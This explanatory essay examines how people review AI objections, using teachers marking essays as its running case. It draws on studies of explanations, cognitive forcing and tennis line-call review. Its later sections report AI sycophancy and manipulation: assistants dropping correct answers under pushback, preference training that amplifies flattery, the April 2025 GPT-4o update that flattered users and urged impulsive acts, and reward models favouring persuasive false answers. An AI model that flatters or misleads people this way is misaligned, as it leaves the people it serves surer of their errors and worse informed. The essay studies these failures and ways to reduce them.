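In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades and tuition debts. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. When the two predictions differed, participants switched to the AI's 42.9% of the time (48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong). Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%.

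Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. People spent less than five seconds on this stage in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it didn't follow it. But the AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, and people generally spent about half as long on its view when it agreed with them. Reviewers may still read the AI's reasons when it disagrees with them.

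Text explanations were persuasive, but they didn't help everyone tell good advice from bad. People with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched in 77% of disputes when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues tested the text and bar charts in a second round with a different AI model, so format may not explain all of the difference between these versions and the others.

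Other work suggests that reviewers shouldn't be too impressed by a good explanation. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), an AI checked health claims, and its advice changed people's beliefs about as much with a bad explanation as with none. Good explanations changed beliefs more, but their quality mattered much less than whether people saw any AI advice. *Who Does What?* (2026) found that language models produced explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in much the same words. If an AI can argue equally well that a paragraph is "developed" and that it is "limited", the teacher learns little from how well it argues.

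An objection can take several forms, and a note can combine them.

| Form | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Page 41 of the textbook gives 1869" | The teacher can check it without trusting the AI | It helps only if she looks |
| Reasons | "The paragraph links Egypt's debts to the occupation" | She knows what to reread | They can sound just as good when the AI is wrong |
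| Stated confidence | "80% sure" | She can decide which notes deserve most time | It misleads her if such notes are right less often than that |
| A question | "Does the third sentence explain why Britain stayed?" | She has to reread the passage to answer | She may not realise that the AI disagrees with her |

Evidence is best when a dispute can be checked. In the conspiracy-belief experiments, an AI lost most of its persuasive effect when it argued without evidence. Reasons are more useful when the dispute is a matter of judgement, because they can direct the teacher to a sentence she overlooked. This works only if she judges the sentence itself and not how well the note is written.

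A confidence figure should show how often the AI is right when it disagrees with this reviewer. That rate can be far lower than the AI's general accuracy. The lie-detection experiment suggests that a higher figure is not always more persuasive.

None of these experiments compared questions with plain objections. A question seems well suited to a judgement dispute, because it doesn't imply that there is one right answer. The note should still begin by stating the disagreement, for example "You gave 12 and the AI gave 14, because of the paragraph on Egypt." Otherwise the reviewer may misread which side the AI is on, as some of Wu and colleagues' participants did.

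The switch rates Spillner and colleagues found also give a rough idea of when an objection is too weak to send. If an objection has probability p of being right, reviewers who behave like their participants will correct a mistake with probability 0.48p and introduce one with probability 0.34(1 − p). A correction is more likely than a new mistake when p is above about 41%. The threshold should be higher if reading notes takes up valuable time, and lower if, as in cancer screening, the mistakes the AI might catch are much worse than the ones it might cause.

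### Making the reviewer think

A better explanation won't help someone who barely reads it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people as they make a decision so that they think it through instead of relying on a mental shortcut. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

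| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, but when the AI was wrong, people would still have done better without its help. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the table implies that on the rest, people were right about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. People who thought harder apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad. The confidence figure made no significant difference.

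Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it again. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. But they didn't find the task harder, and their average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss of goodwill may therefore be small for a short task, though a teacher with 200 essays might mind a 30-second wait more.

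Forcing also helped some people more than others. The full task was to pick both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the full task from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Later work gives more reasons for caution. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested three forcing steps ("read first", "highlight" and "formulate") on people working with AI text that sometimes contained invented claims. The researchers expected all three to help, but *Who Does What?* cites this work as evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance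 or trust.

A teacher who has marked an essay before seeing the AI's view has already completed the main forcing step. Marking first may also have a drawback, since participants in the dropout experiment who took longer over their first choice were less likely to switch. The remaining step is to make her consider the objection, which a school could reserve for disputes that matter. It might ask her for a sentence about the disputed passage only when two marks would change the pupil's grade.

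### Who has the final say

The reviewer can settle a dispute, with or without having to give a written reason. A third person can settle it without knowing which view is the AI's, or the AI can have the last word. None of the experiments described here compared all four rules, so the following matches are partly a matter of judgement.

| Dispute | Who should settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable, and the reviewer can see the evidence | The reviewer alone | The evidence settles it, whoever looks |
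| Checkable, but the reviewer can't check it | The AI if it has proved very accurate on such cases, otherwise a specialist | The reviewer could only guess whom to trust |
| Judgement, with little at stake | The reviewer, with a short written reason if the gap is large | Her mark may be as defensible as the AI's |
| Judgement, with a lot at stake | A third person who doesn't know which view is the AI's | Neither side should win because of who it is |
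| Value | Whoever is responsible for the policy | The same question will come up again |

A written reason gives the reviewer an incentive to reread the work and lets a colleague check her decision later. But arguing for a mark may make her surer of it, as revising seems to have done for some ICLR referees. Reviewers may also worry about how their reasons look. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which workers used an AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. A teacher who has to write "I changed this because the AI was right" for her head of department may prefer to keep her original mark of 12. It would be safer to ask her what she found in the passage, without asking who suggested the change.

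The third person shouldn't know which view is the AI's, because the label can sway her, as it may have swayed the Swedish screening panels. Removing the label may not be enough, since people can often recognise a chatbot from its messages. The school could rewrite both views in the same short format, present them in random order, and have the third person mark the essay before reading either.

The third person should first ask whether the teacher's mark is defensible, as under Ofqual's rules, rather than which mark she prefers.

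The department can decide once whether pupils who are new to English should lose marks for clumsy sentences, and apply the answer to all of them, including those whose marks the AI didn't dispute. A third marker can't settle the question, because she can only add another opinion. The AI shouldn't decide it either, because no record of accuracy could show that it is right about fairness.

### What happened when a machine could overrule umpires

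Line calls in tennis are well suited to a machine's decision because the ball lands either in or out, and the umpire knows nothing important that the cameras miss. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then decided the call, and a screen showed the result to the crowd.

Almog and colleagues studied how the officials' own calls changed when players could challenge them. They compared 109 matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it, which was possible because Hawk-Eye had tracked the ball at some tournaments before challenges were allowed. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the rate of mistaken first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, had reported that umpires made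 fewer mistakes overall, and Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* put the reduction at 8%. The newer estimate is about the same size but looks less certain. There is no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye could correct them.

The type of mistake changed more clearly. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the rate at which officials wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. On serves this close to the line, the officials' overall error rate rose by 7.3 points.

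The likely reason is that reversing an "out" call is more awkward. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. An "out" call has already stopped play, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Officials seem to have avoided "out" calls on close balls for this reason. They also called more close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call earlier in the match, and this reaction was stronger than their shift toward "out" after an overturned "in" call.

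The researchers couldn't assign review to tournaments at random. When they compared only tournaments held both with and without it, the estimated shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Still, a school should expect something similar if it lets an AI overrule teachers. Teachers may start marking generously if raising a low mark leads to a meeting with the pupil's parents but lowering a high one has no consequences. A single error rate could hide this, so the school should count marks that are too high separately from those that are too low.

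Review did leave fewer wrong calls standing. For every 100 balls within 100 mm of a line, about 13.9 calls were wrong without review. With it, officials got about 12.5 wrong, and successful challenges reduced this to 9.0, so most of their mistakes still stood. But fewer mistakes aren't always better if some do more harm than others. Almog and colleagues calculate that a forecast assuming officials won't change their behaviour will overstate the value of review if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

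Even an accurate machine can fail because of human error. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calls. According to Lethbridge Herald's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025), someone accidentally switched the system off for three points of a match, and a shot that clearly landed past the baseline drew no call. *you still cannot be serious!*, from City St George's, points out that Wimbledon didn't seem to offer a formal challenge system or a human override during matches. If the AI decides, someone must still be responsible for noticing when it fails and have the authority to step in.

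### A worked example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a teacher and an AI both mark the same 1,000 short science answers, each worth one mark or none, and senior examiners could determine the correct mark for each. The teacher is right on 85% of the answers and the AI on 90%, and their errors are independent. These accuracies are invented, and a school would have to measure its own.

The teacher marks everything before she sees the AI's marks, and makes 150 mistakes. When the school compares the two sets of marks, they agree on 780 answers, including 15 that both the teacher and the AI marked incorrectly. That leaves 220 disputes. The AI is right in 135 of them and the teacher in 85.

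Under one rule, the teacher reads each objection and decides alone. We assume this takes two minutes per dispute, and that she switches to the AI's mark as often as the participants in the dropout experiment switched, 48% of the time when the AI is right and 34% when it is wrong. Under the other rule, every dispute goes to a third marker who doesn't know which mark is the AI's. We assume the third marker takes five minutes per dispute and is right 80% of the time, whichever side is right.

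| | Teacher decides | Third marker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks corrected | 65 | 108 |
| Right marks changed to wrong ones | 29 | 17 |
| Mistakes left in the 1,000 answers | 114 | 59 |
| Time spent on disputes | 440 minutes | 1,100 minutes |

The third marker removes 55 more mistakes but takes an extra 660 minutes, or 12 minutes per mistake. That is probably worth the time for a final exam but probably not for homework.

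If the AI decided every dispute, 100 mistakes would remain and nobody would spend time settling disputes. This is better than letting the teacher decide, because she rejects just over half of the AI's correct objections. But the AI would also overturn 85 marks that she had got right, about three times as many as she would wrongly change. A third marker does better than the AI only if that marker is right in more than 61% of disputes.

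Sending the third marker only the 126 disputes in which the teacher keeps her mark would take 1,070 minutes in total, only half an hour less than sending every dispute, because the teacher would also have to read the notes. It would leave 69 mistakes instead of 59, since nobody would check the 29 cases in which the teacher had wrongly given way.

The results are worse if the teacher and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose their accuracies stay the same but they are both wrong on 60 answers instead of 15. They would have only 130 disputes, and the third marker would leave 86 mistakes, compared with 120 if the teacher decided. No rule for settling disputes can correct the 60 shared mistakes, because nobody disputes them. To estimate how common such mistakes are, the school could also give the third marker 200 randomly chosen answers on which the teacher and the AI agree, without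 saying which they are. About four would be wrong if the errors were independent, and about 14 if they overlapped this much. The check would take another 1,000 minutes.

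## When reviewers' ratings train the AI that disputes them

A teacher and an AI can make the same mistakes because they find the same answers difficult. The AI can also learn the teacher's mistakes, because developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose the teacher can rate the AI's notes, and she presses thumbs down whenever a note disputes her mark. If the developer trains the next version on ratings like hers, that version will be more sycophantic and dispute fewer marks, including wrong ones.

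### How ratings change an AI's answers

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction of what raters will choose:

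chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developer then trains the AI to give answers that score well, without letting it move too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × score)

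Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

The ratings in this example are made up. Each rater sees a wrong mark and two notes about it, one endorsing the mark and one disputing it. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the endorsement, the reward model will score it higher than the dispute by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Before preference training, the AI endorses wrong marks 30% of the time.

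| Training pressure (β) | Wrong marks endorsed if 60 of 100 raters prefer endorsement | Wrong marks endorsed if 45 of 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 26% |
| 5 | 76% | 14% |
| 10 | 96% | 5% |

A 60–40 preference can turn into almost total agreement because training keeps pushing the AI towards the higher-scoring kind of answer, even after it gives that kind 60% of the time. The same process reduces sycophancy if most raters prefer corrections. It also does less harm to a model that already gives the right answer nearly every time. If the AI endorsed only 1% of wrong marks before training, a 60–40 preference and a β of 5 would raise the rate to 7%.

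The example assumes that all endorsements get the same score. Real scores vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely well.

This can happen even when raters aren't vain. A teacher who judges the accuracy of notes by whether they agree with her own answer will sincerely prefer the ones that do, so her ratings will favour an AI that repeats her mistakes over one that could correct them.

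### Evidence that raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of human ratings. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, then calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer by at most about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify a small preference.

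"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found that five AI assistants gave way easily when users challenged their answers. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its developers began optimising it against the reward model, and only some forms of sycophancy increased afterwards, so ratings were probably not the only cause.

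A newer paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), tests this by comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training. It covers three small models whose developers had released a version from every stage. The table averages the paper's scores across the three models.

| Test | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
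|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped a correct answer after pushback | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Took the user's side on a matter of opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validated or avoided challenging people seeking advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But human raters may still bear some responsibility. In all three models' preference data, the answers that raters or their substitutes chose were more sycophantic on average than the ones they rejected, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Other AI systems that had themselves been through preference training also wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so human preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly.

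Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and shifted further if the source was a professor than if it was unreliable. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every version with later training dropped its answer more often. Text-prediction models did often give way in Yang and colleagues' test, perhaps because the pushback included arguments and citations.

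When the objection named another answer, most of the fully or partly trained assistants gave up answers they were sure of about as often as ones they were unsure of. So if the AI says a paragraph is "developed" and the teacher replies "No, it's limited", the AI may back down even if it was right, and she would learn very little from that about which of them was right.

Those models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave better. Anthropic reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a concern about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests excessive discouragement. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party leaderboard, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5 and the main version of GPT-5 a score of 5.2. These figures suggest progress between two older models,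 but a leaderboard entry is weak evidence, and a low score on one test doesn't show how an AI will respond to a teacher who objects repeatedly.

### What affirming answers do to people

Sycophancy also affects the people who then rate the answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models affirmed users' actions (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in a personal conflict, the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

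The study's headline figure is that AI models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, averaged over the Reddit posts and a set of general advice questions. On the advice questions, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models about 48 points more often.

In three experiments, the researchers compared people who received affirming responses with people whose AI disapproved of their actions. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-round chat. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were, on seven-point scales, after an affirming response.

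| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In the real conflicts, those differences meant that people were 25% more convinced and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the response came from a human made a detectable difference to either result.

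No group received a neutral response, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. In the Michigan experiment, agreement raised people's confidence but disagreement didn't significantly lower it, which suggests affirmation may account for much of the gap. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

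People preferred the AI that had affirmed them. They rated its responses 9% to 15% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, so they didn't seem to notice that the affirming AI was less impartial. A developer that trained on these quality ratings would be rewarding the AI for making people surer that they were right.

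### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause this. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

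User feedback also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial that measures users' preferences is unlikely to catch sycophancy because users can enjoy it.

OpenAI did not report how much the thumbs data contributed compared with the other changes. Still, its account is a reason not to generalise too far from Yang and colleagues' small models. Preference training may add little sycophancy in one system and a lot in another, depending on which ratings the developer uses and how much weight it gives them.

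### Remedies and their limits

Raters could check the facts before choosing. A rater who looks up when the Suez Canal opened will prefer the note that defends 1869, even if she had thought the date was wrong. But checking takes time, and it helps only when the disputed point can be checked.

Asking more people is easier, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. If five raters each have an independent 30% chance of choosing the wrong note, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time, but if the same thing misleads all five, the majority will still be wrong 30% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who work under the same conditions may share biases, which a developer can't remove by checking whether the raters agree.

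A developer could instead ask for separate scores for accuracy and liking, so that a teacher can report that a note annoyed her but was right. The two scores may still influence each other, since participants in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the affirming AI 6% to 8% higher for competence. The developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a note endorsing a wrong mark gets 5 for liking and 2 for accuracy, while a note disputing it gets 3 and 4. The disputing note gets the higher total only if accuracy has more than half the weight.

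Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user's false belief. In the made-up example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and keep the AI's endorsement of wrong marks at 30%. The method aims to stop preference training from increasing sycophancy, so it wouldn't remove sycophancy the AI had already learned. The developer would also need to know which beliefs were false, because penalising all agreement would teach the AI to dispute correct marks.

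Expert panels can supply some of that knowledge. They could judge a sample of disputes without knowing which view was the AI's, and the developer could reward the AI for objections the panel found sound, whether or not the teacher liked them. This is expensive, and in disputes over matters of judgement the AI might learn the panel's tastes. Experts also need enough authority to influence the developer's decisions, which OpenAI's testers lacked. The company has since committed to blocking releases over concerns like theirs, even when user trials look good.

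Written principles can tell a model to disagree when it has grounds. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model favoured less sycophantic answers after they added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation. Stanford reports that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, though that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded that such goals must be backed by strong tests.

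A school could run a simple test by answering the same objection from the AI once with "I don't agree" and once with a good reason, then checking whether the AI keeps its view in the first case and reconsiders in the second. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar method with commercial models, replaying a conversation with only the user's message changed. Without comparing the AI's responses to the two replies, the school could mistake an AI that changes its answer whenever anyone asks twice for one that defers to the teacher.

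### Persuading raters when the AI is wrong

Training on reviewers' ratings could also produce an AI that disputes correct assessments and persuades reviewers to change them. Reviewers reward the answer that seems right to them, and a false answer can seem right if it is well argued.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. Five online workers judged each pair of answers, one explaining why a misconception was wrong and the other designed to defend it convincingly. The workers couldn't look anything up online. They usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They weren't rating replies to their own messages, so hurt pride probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

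The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, scoring the false answer above the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the chosen answer was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. With an ideal reward model that always scored truthful answers higher, the figure was about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the Claude 2 reward model scored a false one higher.

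This shows that ratings can reward persuasive errors, but it doesn't show that training on those ratings made Claude 2 better at misleading people. The experiments in which chatbots argued for wrong answers are closer to a real dispute. In those, the chatbot often persuaded people who had been confident and right, especially when it could argue at length.

A school could create the same incentive by judging an AI on how often teachers accept its objections. In the made-up figures below, two AIs each send 100 objections, half of them right.

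| | AI that argues well for anything | AI that persuades mainly when right |
|---|---|---|
| Right objections accepted | 30 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Wrong objections accepted | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Total accepted | 60 | 45 |
| Corrections minus new mistakes | 0 | 25 |

The first AI has the higher acceptance rate, although it leaves the marks no more accurate than before. To calculate the last row, the school would need someone other than the teacher to check a sample of the objections she accepted.
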